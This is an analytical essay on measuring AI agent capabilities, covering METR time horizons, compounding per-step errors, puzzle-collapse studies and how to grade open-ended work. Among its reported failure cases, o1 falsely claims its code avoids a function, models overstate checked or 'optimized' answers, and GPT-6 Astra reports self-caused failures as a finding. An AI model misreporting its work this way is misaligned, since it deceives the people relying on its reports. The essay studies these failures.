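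METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task, not a thousand-hour one, because a thousand people could work on them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. Over six runs per task, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

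This limits how much a user gains by retrying failed tasks. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would leave only one task in eight unsolved, but with GPT-5 at least a third would stay unsolved however many times the user tried. A user who logs errors by type can learn which kinds of task always fail and, by not delegating them, may do much better than the average success rate suggests.

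METR bases its human task times on professionals who have little background on the project, much like a new hire or a freelancer. A programmer who knows the code might do a "two-hour" task much faster, so a model with a two-hour horizon may not replace two hours of that programmer's day. Horizons also differ by subject. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

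### Where the horizon stood in November 2026

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

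Faisal gives no confidence interval for the work-week estimate, and results from earlier in the year suggest that it could be wide. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had too few hard tasks. It contained 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails in order to locate the point where its success rate falls to 50%. Without them, the fitted curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks.

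The interval for Opus 4.6 includes 40 hours, a full work week, so the old suite could hardly have distinguished that model from one whose true horizon was that long. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The obvious remedy was to use longer tasks.

But timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This was already true of the longest tasks in the previous version, which METR released in January 2026. That version had 228 tasks, up from 170. Of the 31 that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.

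In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

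The doubling time is more reliable because an error that changes every human time by the same factor doesn't affect it. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, a 40-hour horizon would really be 20 hours, but it would still double at the same rate. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's strongest people attempted the hardest tasks, which could cause such an error. Guesswork might cause another if estimators exaggerate the length of week-long tasks more than day-long ones, making the horizon appear to double faster than it does.

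METR's original chart showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Faisal and Newsroom America both give four months for that chart, which is closer to METR's January figure of 131 days for the period since 2023. The January figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two January figures, so it gives no clear sign that progress sped up or slowed down during 2026. It is still far faster than the original trend, because doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 3.3.

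Changing the tasks can change the trend even when the models stay the same. When METR switched to its January task suite, its estimate of the task length GPT-5 can finish rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models, the measured doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

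The horizon has been hard to forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the best model by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra thought that was much too low and guessed over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured. The reported work week falls between the two guesses, though the comparison is loose because the task suite is new.

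Kinniment and colleagues had trouble measuring tasks that depend on judgement, as well as week-long tasks. The update includes a few judgement tasks, and models did worse on them than on coding. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR can estimate a doubling time for coding, but it has too few judgement tasks to estimate one for judgement.

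### What a plateau would look like

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. If models were reaching a limit, the line would flatten, and each new release would have about the same horizon as the last. In 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted past horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR rejects a logistic trend, which levels off, because it has seen no evidence of slowing.

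The absence of a bend is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the early part of a levelling-off curve looks exponential. Suppose growth slows smoothly towards a ceiling of K hours. When an unlimited trend would have reached x hours, the limited one reaches

x/(1 + x/K)

With x = 40, a ceiling of 1,000 hours gives a horizon of 38 hours, and a ceiling of 100 hours gives 29. An interval similar to the one for Opus 4.6 would include both. After two more doublings, which take about seven months at the reported rate, x would be 160 and the horizons would be 138 and 62 hours. So the data to late 2026 rule out a limit that models have already reached, but not one a few doublings away.

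A plateau might also affect only reliability. If the 50% horizon kept rising while the 80% horizon stalled, models would sometimes finish longer tasks than before without becoming more reliable on short ones. Many users describe something like this, but METR has measured very similar trends for the two horizons. When GPT-5 came out, its 50% and 80% horizons were both about 25% above the previous bests.

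If difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length, the trend in time horizons could show a false bend or hide a real one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth across that range may have required little new ability. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, so the problem matters less for recent models, unless difficulty also levels off among week-long tasks.

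Cotra argues that long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Several people can hardly share the work of debugging a single failing test, but a month-long software project splits quite naturally into parts. Cotra suspects that many large projects are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. At the extreme, agents that could dependably finish 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work. The time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in what a single agent can do.

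Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into shorter tasks will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would remove the credit for work that people can share out. Working on one hard conjecture for a year may be a better example of a truly long task, which is one reason the mathematical results of 2026 matter so much to this debate.

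Even a clear plateau would not prove a built-in limit. To find its cause, researchers would have to look at how individual runs fail.

### What clean tasks leave out

METR scores thousands of runs by program, so its tasks need a definite right answer and complete instructions. Most jobs involve other people, missing information and results that no program can grade. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work, and in its original study agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, which can pass code that a colleague would refuse to merge.

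Clean tasks also resemble the ones that developers use for training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, though only about a year of its data there predates reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's doubling time could likewise hold steady even if models had stopped improving at open-ended work.

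Ramez Naam, an author and investor, goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) and argues that these trends badly misrepresent real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI, he put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours.

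The gap is large, but part of it may come from the tasks people assign. METR checks that its tasks are possible, while an employee may ask for something no one could do with the files and permissions provided. Suppose 15% of requests are like that, and the imaginary model from earlier performs as before on the rest. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it would need to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon would fall from 65 minutes to about 6 minutes with no change in the model. Its 50% horizon would fall less, from 12 hours to about 6.5 hours. Naam includes impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison, along with doubts about the index used to extend METR's results to newer models.

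Naam also points out that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. A fixed share of impossible requests would explain why the horizon was low better than why it grew slowly. But if employees gave the models harder work as the models improved, the internal horizon would lag for the same reason that a user's failure rate can rise after an upgrade. OpenAI could test this by running each new model on a saved sample of June's requests.

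## Why long tasks still contain mistakes

A model can get almost every step right and still fail most long tasks, because a single uncorrected mistake may spoil the result. The simplest way to calculate this assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting through n steps is then pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives

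n = ln s / ln p

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

If a model's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the gain looks small on a test made of single steps, but the model can finish tasks about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't.

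Fixing mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. If a model with 99% accuracy fixes nine out of ten of its errors, it can finish tasks as long as a model with 99.9% accuracy that fixes none. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a second pass cuts a 10% chance of error to about 1%. That works only if the second pass makes unrelated mistakes. If the model has learned something false, it may well make an error on the first pass and miss it on the second.

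### Testing the formula with the plan supplied

To test whether per-step accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the first word is "apple" (12) and the second is "chair" (−30), the correct totals are 12 and −18.

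The first models tested had between 4 and 32 billion weights and had to answer without any reasoning text. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been the same on every turn, it would have had to be about 95.5% or less, well below its first-turn score. Its accuracy therefore fell as the runs went on.

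The likely causes of the fall were the longer context and the model's own earlier mistakes, which might be leading to new ones. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. Adding errors didn't change the length, so any further loss had to come from the errors.

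The researchers found both effects and call the second one self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. The largest tested, with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering avoided this decline, and were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in their context was wrong.

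The researchers suggest two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may orient a model less toward continuing the text and more toward getting the answer right, or it may help that these models discard their old reasoning and work out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't use reasoning text, while telling them to check their answers only partly worked. This suggests that when a long session has gone wrong, users are more likely to fix it by starting a new one with a corrected summary than by complaining again in the old one.

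In a final test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning text, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not handle more than six words. With reasoning text, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These 2025 models are now dated, but their results illustrate the formula well. At a constant error rate, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,900, so both would have scored above 99.9% on a test of single additions.

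Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and the scoring gave no credit for noticing a mistake and undoing it. The researchers describe doing well on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. But they also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tests, including one where the agent shops online.

### Whether the risk changes during a task

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. Ord assumed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

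The constant rate also fixes the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

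GPT-5 fits Ord's constant-rate model less well. From its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes, which is 0.18 of the 50% horizon. METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model implies about three times. The gap remained in July 2026, when *Current Limitations of LLMs* put Claude Mythos's 80% horizon at around 3 hours and its 50% horizon at around 17 hours.

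So success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies. The models do worse than predicted on short tasks and better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon. This may be because the risk is highest at the start. For example, an agent might misread the instructions in the first ten minutes, but be fairly safe if it gets through that period without a mistake. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

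But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, and its risk of failure stays constant during each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 118 minutes and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, which is the same ratio as GPT-5's.

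Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. No matter how precisely METR measures a curve of this kind, the curve alone cannot show that the risk falls during a task. The size of the mismatch also depends on how the curve is fitted, since Zhao's fit for GPT-5 implies a ratio of about 0.29, close to Ord's prediction.

Running the same task repeatedly provides a better test. If every minute carries the same risk of failure, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, because both take 120 minutes. This remains true for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at both lengths. If the risk falls as a task goes on, succeeding once at the two-hour task should be more likely than succeeding twice at the one-hour task, and if the risk rises, it should be less likely.

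When Zhao made this comparison with METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For all five of the strongest models in METR's older release, including GPT-5, the results pointed to a rising risk. Results from the newer release were less consistent, and the effect disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. A rising risk might mean that errors build up, as they did in the addition task, or that a task which takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for a model. To find out which, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

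### What the mistakes look like

The formulas treat all errors the same, but the errors take several recognisable forms. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about models from early 2025, documents many of them.

The hardest mistake to spot is often a plausible step that is false. In the essay's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to solve a sliding puzzle with named pieces. Its answer looked like a normal list of moves, and it wrote in its reasoning that it had double-checked the solution several times. But in the seventh move, it described the piece called Snake as moving both left, into a square occupied by another piece, and to position 6, where Snake already was. When asked about the move, Claude corrected the description but left the illegal move in.

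Models also report success too early. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel got an error message about an outdated function and asked OpenAI's o1 to stop using it. Twice, o1 falsely reported that its new code avoided the function. When he pressed it again, o1 used a replacement that didn't exist.

A third kind of mistake is losing track of a constraint. The author was writing a story with Claude, set on a planet where most people are hundreds of years old, and had stated that one character was young. About 1,000 tokens later, Claude gave the character far too many years of experience. The whole conversation was only about 5,000 tokens long, so the earlier detail still fit easily in Claude's context. Claude had applied the general rule about the planet instead of the exception.

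Mistakes about where things are can be just as basic. In another story, a character left a jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket. Later in the scene, Claude had her touch the object in her pocket, as if she were still wearing the jacket.

Finally, a model may make a poor choice about what to try next. One person repeatedly beat o1 at noughts and crosses in a single chat, using the same strategy each time. When encouraged to try something new, o1 made moves that seemed random or were mirror images of moves that had already lost.

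These examples are nearly two years old, and users of current models may never see some of them. By early 2025, METR had reviewed 63 failed runs and found that newer models were already much better than GPT-4 at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it. They still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. Spatial problems have lasted longer. *Current Limitations of LLMs* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored under 10% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games whose rules the player has to work out.

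### Separating the causes

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by someone who has worked at METR, suggests five reasons why mistakes are more common in long tasks and calls for experiments to tell them apart. A user can test each reason fairly directly by changing one thing and keeping the model the same.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
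| Long tasks need more judgement | Spell out what a good result looks like | Failures become much rarer |
| Long tasks need specialist knowledge | Add the notes a specialist would use | Failures become rarer even with a vague goal |
| More steps mean more random slips | Run the same task several times | The mistakes come in different places |
| The context is unfamiliar or full of the model's own errors | Restart halfway from a short, corrected record | The second half goes better |
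| The model manages time and resources badly | Let a person set the schedule and decide when to drop an approach | The result improves although the model still does the work |

The fourth row combines two causes: errors in the record and the record's unfamiliar length. Sinha and colleagues' method separates them by correcting the errors without shortening the record, so that length is the only cause left.

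Random slips explain some of these mistakes, but they can't explain all of them. For example, GPT-5 failed some of the tasks near its time horizon on every run. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs all had the same outcome in 83% of cases in METR's data, when about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. Random slips also don't explain why a model's time horizon is so much longer in some fields than in others.

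The essay's author doubts that a lack of expertise matters much in METR's tasks, since the models know those subjects well, but thinks it may matter a great deal in other work. The author thinks poor time management is a neglected explanation. A model can write a small script without planning, but to get the best result from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment, it has to decide how to divide the time and when to give up on an idea. Models are often bad at estimating how long their work takes.

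When asked directly for the shortest solution to the sliding puzzle, GPT-4.5 moved pieces around until they were in place and then called its 30 moves "carefully reasoned and optimized". An online solver needed 15. But when the author first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable search method. Given the actual puzzle in the next message, it wrote a program that found the 15-move answer. At least in Claude's case, the earlier failure came from its choice of approach, because the same model solved the puzzle once the conversation had pointed it towards a better one.

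### Puzzles that suddenly become too hard

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported failures that looked more like a limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum.

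Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning text, and did the same with a pair of DeepSeek models. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning text did as well or better. On medium ones, reasoning text helped. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to about zero for every model, including OpenAI's o3-mini. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning text, even though most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. In the conference version of the paper, the researchers call this a fundamental limit on how far reasoning text can help current models.

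The per-step formula predicts some of the collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the Tower of Hanoi 77% of the time with 8 disks, 36% of the time with 10 and less than 2% of the time with 12. The success rate drops sharply with more disks, although the accuracy of each move never changes. Sinha and colleagues think the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and then made a mistake in carrying it out. But the formula doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

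Lawsen (2025) criticized the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. In River Crossing, players must take pairs of people across a river in a small boat while following rules about who can be left together. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple team had counted every answer to those versions as a failure.

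Lawsen also blamed the length of the answers. At ten tokens per move, a complete solution for 13 disks would not fit into 64,000 tokens. But Lawsen acknowledged that most models had failed before nine disks, well short of that limit. Lawsen therefore argued that the models cut their answers short to save space, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though budget constraints kept the number of trials small.

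The objection about River Crossing is decisive for the versions it covers, but it does not address the collapse on the other three puzzles. The programming result is harder to interpret. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have been recalling a famous solution, though the program would still satisfy someone who needs the puzzle solved. One side tested whether the models could carry out thousands of moves by hand, and the other tested whether they knew how to get them done.

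A larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026), tested six models on nine types of puzzle, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy again dropped sharply as the puzzles got harder, with the steepest fall between the third and fourth levels of difficulty. Longer reasoning text did not reliably help.

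The drop came at different points for different models. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the puzzles and handled logic problems up to the sixth level, but it failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve a Rubik's Cube at the sixth level. A single limit shared by all language models probably wouldn't produce such varied results. Answers in the wrong format also counted as failures, even if the reasoning behind them was sound.

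That study tested six models, including the Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Apple had used. GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro performed best. Models newer than those in Apple's paper still collapsed on these puzzles, though better models generally got further before they failed. The results don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still collapse.

### Reading an error log

Users who record only whether each task failed can't tell whether a model has reached a limit or is doing longer work. Suppose a user gave last year's model 100 tasks of 20 steps each, where one wrong step fails the task. If the model got 98% of steps right, about 33 tasks would fail. This year's model gets 99.7% of steps right, but the user now gives it 100 tasks of 200 steps each, and about 45 fail. The error rate per step has fallen by more than five-sixths, while the number of failed tasks has risen by about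 a third. To detect the improvement, the user needs to record how long each task was, in steps or in hours of human work, and where the first mistake occurred.

The timing of first mistakes is informative only when compared with the number of runs still free of mistakes. If 10 of 100 runs go wrong in the first hour and 9 of the remaining 90 in the second, the risk is steady at 10% an hour. If 27 of the 90 go wrong in the second hour, the risk has tripled. The user can then restart some of those runs from a corrected record. If the risk drops back, the model's own errors or the cluttered context probably caused the increase. If it doesn't, the later steps may be harder. A risk that falls from hour to hour is more ambiguous, because the hardest tasks tend to fail early and leave the easier ones.

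Longer work at a low error rate should produce mistakes that come in different places on each run and that the model fixes when someone points them out. A limit should look more like what Dai and Fan found in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. In May 2026, they asked more than a hundred versions of various models to count repeated symbols, such as a row of a's. Each model counted accurately up to some length and then abruptly began to guess. Google's Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 symbols. After that it kept answering 60 and, for longer rows, 100. Models that wrote reasoning text used several times as many tokens but counted hardly any further, and some did worse.

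Dai and Fan's results don't require their conclusion that models lack a general ability to follow rules. Newer models could often count further than older ones, and an agent can avoid the problem by counting with a line of code. A user who finds a sharp boundary like this should try a tool, a clean context and the next model before calling it a limit. The strongest sign of a limit would be the same failure at the same point across several generations of models, even with tools and a clean context.

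Any log of first mistakes depends on someone being able to locate them. This is easy for a puzzle or a program with good tests, but two experienced readers of a research plan or a novel may disagree about whether it contains a mistake at all.

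## Judging open-ended work that has no answer key

No program can mark a research plan, a chart for general readers or a proposal for a new bus network. People have to judge such work, and their tastes and expectations affect the score. Evaluators can take four precautions to limit this effect, though each can fail. They can write down the standard before they see the work, hide the author's identity from expert graders, have people do the same task for comparison, and ask whether anyone would use the result.

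### Setting the standard in advance

Evaluators who choose their criteria after reading the answers tend to reward whatever the answers contain. For example, an attractive map in a model's bus plan can make maps seem important. Criteria written beforehand might instead require a stop within 400 metres of every school and a cost below the current budget.

Epoch AI tests models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked each result against the list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

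A list like this covers only the faults somebody foresaw. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The work would have earned full marks on a checklist that covered only whether the pilot ran and produced a finding. One safeguard is to agree beforehand that any error that would mislead the reader fails the whole task, even if it is not on the list.

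An average score is also a poor guide to how many results are usable. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, the model meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 90%, it does so 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern probably holds loosely. A model could improve for a long time without finishing anything to standard, then start to pass many tasks within a few releases.

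### When expert graders disagree

Graders need enough expertise to notice a plausible mistake, but experts often disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) faced this problem when they tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence.

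Even after all this, a human researcher would agree with the test's labels only an estimated 77% of the time. Errors in the labels probably cause some of the disagreement. If every pair had a right answer, and the labels and a new researcher were equally accurate and made their errors independently, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. A flawless judge would then score only about 87% on the test.

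Both steps that raised agreement have drawbacks. In a discussion, people may defer to the most confident or senior person, so the scores from before and after are both worth keeping. Filtering for strong confidence removes the close calls, which may be where good judgement matters most, since a laboratory rarely needs help choosing between a promising project and a hopeless one.

Hiding the author is at least as hard here as when comparing two models. An editor can give all the work the same layout, but in some tasks the content reveals the author. For example, if a research plan cites forty papers and took ten minutes to write, readers will know who wrote it even with the name removed.

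### Using a model as the grader

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators often use another model to grade. Fable 5's judgments matched the researchers' labels on 60% of TASTE's 92 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The margin of error is about ±10 points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance or only slightly worse than the researchers.

Averaging many verdicts helps only if the errors are unrelated. If 25 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict will be right about 85% of the time. Running one model 25 times doesn't provide 25 independent judges, because the model is likely to overvalue the same things on every run.

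A model grader may also share the weaknesses of the model whose work it grades. If training has led both to favour crowded charts, the grader will give high scores to the crowded charts the model produces. Developers who use these scores as a training reward could make the problem worse, since the model would learn to produce whatever the grader overvalues. Evaluators can check for this by having experts grade a random sample of the work without seeing the grader's scores, then looking at where the experts and the grader disagree.

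### Comparing with people and asking who would use the work

Without a human baseline, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or an unreasonable task. People should get the same brief, files and time as the model, and graders should mark both sets of work together. How often competent people fail also matters. If an employer sends back a third of its staff's first drafts and half of a model's, the model is closer to the staff than its failure rate alone suggests.

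*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) used the published work of a leading political scientist as its baseline. It found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. Published work is hard to beat because the scholar and several reviewers have already improved it, but a model may have read the paper and years of criticism of it, which would make the task easier.

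Asking whether anyone would use the result catches faults that a checklist misses. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing software faults, would not be merged into the real project. Fable 5.1 can make an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, so Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work and has dropped it from its test.

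Whether people use a model's work can be a misleading sign of its quality. A manager with a deadline in an hour may send out a poor report, and an expert may ignore a correct result because checking it would take all week. Evaluators should ask graders why they would reject a piece of work, and record "wrong" separately from "not worth my time".

### The judgement tasks of November 2026

METR's update of 20 November 2026 included a direct test of usefulness, in which models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. METR's employees found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

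The graders were well placed to judge, since designing evaluations is their job. But a count of useful designs treats a hopeless idea the same as one that needs another week of work, because neither adds to the total. It would also help to know how many of a capable new employee's proposals METR's staff would call useful, because people also find it hard to invent good evaluations.

In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The result resembles Fable 5's on TASTE and is hard to interpret for the same reason. When human opinion is the only reference, a model can lose marks for a mistake or for a sound judgement that the human graders didn't share. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's move towards such tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models did poorly on open-ended ones.

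Two days earlier, OpenAI had published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), its own account of its researchers' work. Udinmwen (2026) gives the main figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

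In those figures, agents didn't consistently do better on easy-to-check work than on work that needs judgement. They failed most of the inference tasks, even though engineers can test and time inference code. They did much better at monitoring training runs, which requires deciding whether an odd curve matters. The inference tasks may simply have been harder. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is also far below what METR's work-week time horizon would suggest. Naam found a similar gap in earlier data from OpenAI.

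OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so OpenAI's claim covers only carrying out research.

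### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In November, Hong tested six models on Epoch's work, and none met the standard for an employee. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would not accept.

In Epoch's October round, six slightly older models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it.

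They also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks involving judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

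One task gave the models many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a new design. Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into its graph that it no longer communicated effectively, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. A graph can fail this way even if everything in it is accurate. The writer Ethan Mollick described a similar problem in November in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He calls the newest model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer work, and says its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

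Removing the chart task will affect Epoch's scores over time. If a twelfth task had scored 100%, the October average would have been about 68%. The average falls each time Epoch drops a task that a model has mastered. An organisation that keeps only the tasks models still fail could report a flat score for years while handing models more and more of its work, so it should also report results on the original set.

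### A mathematician's working notes

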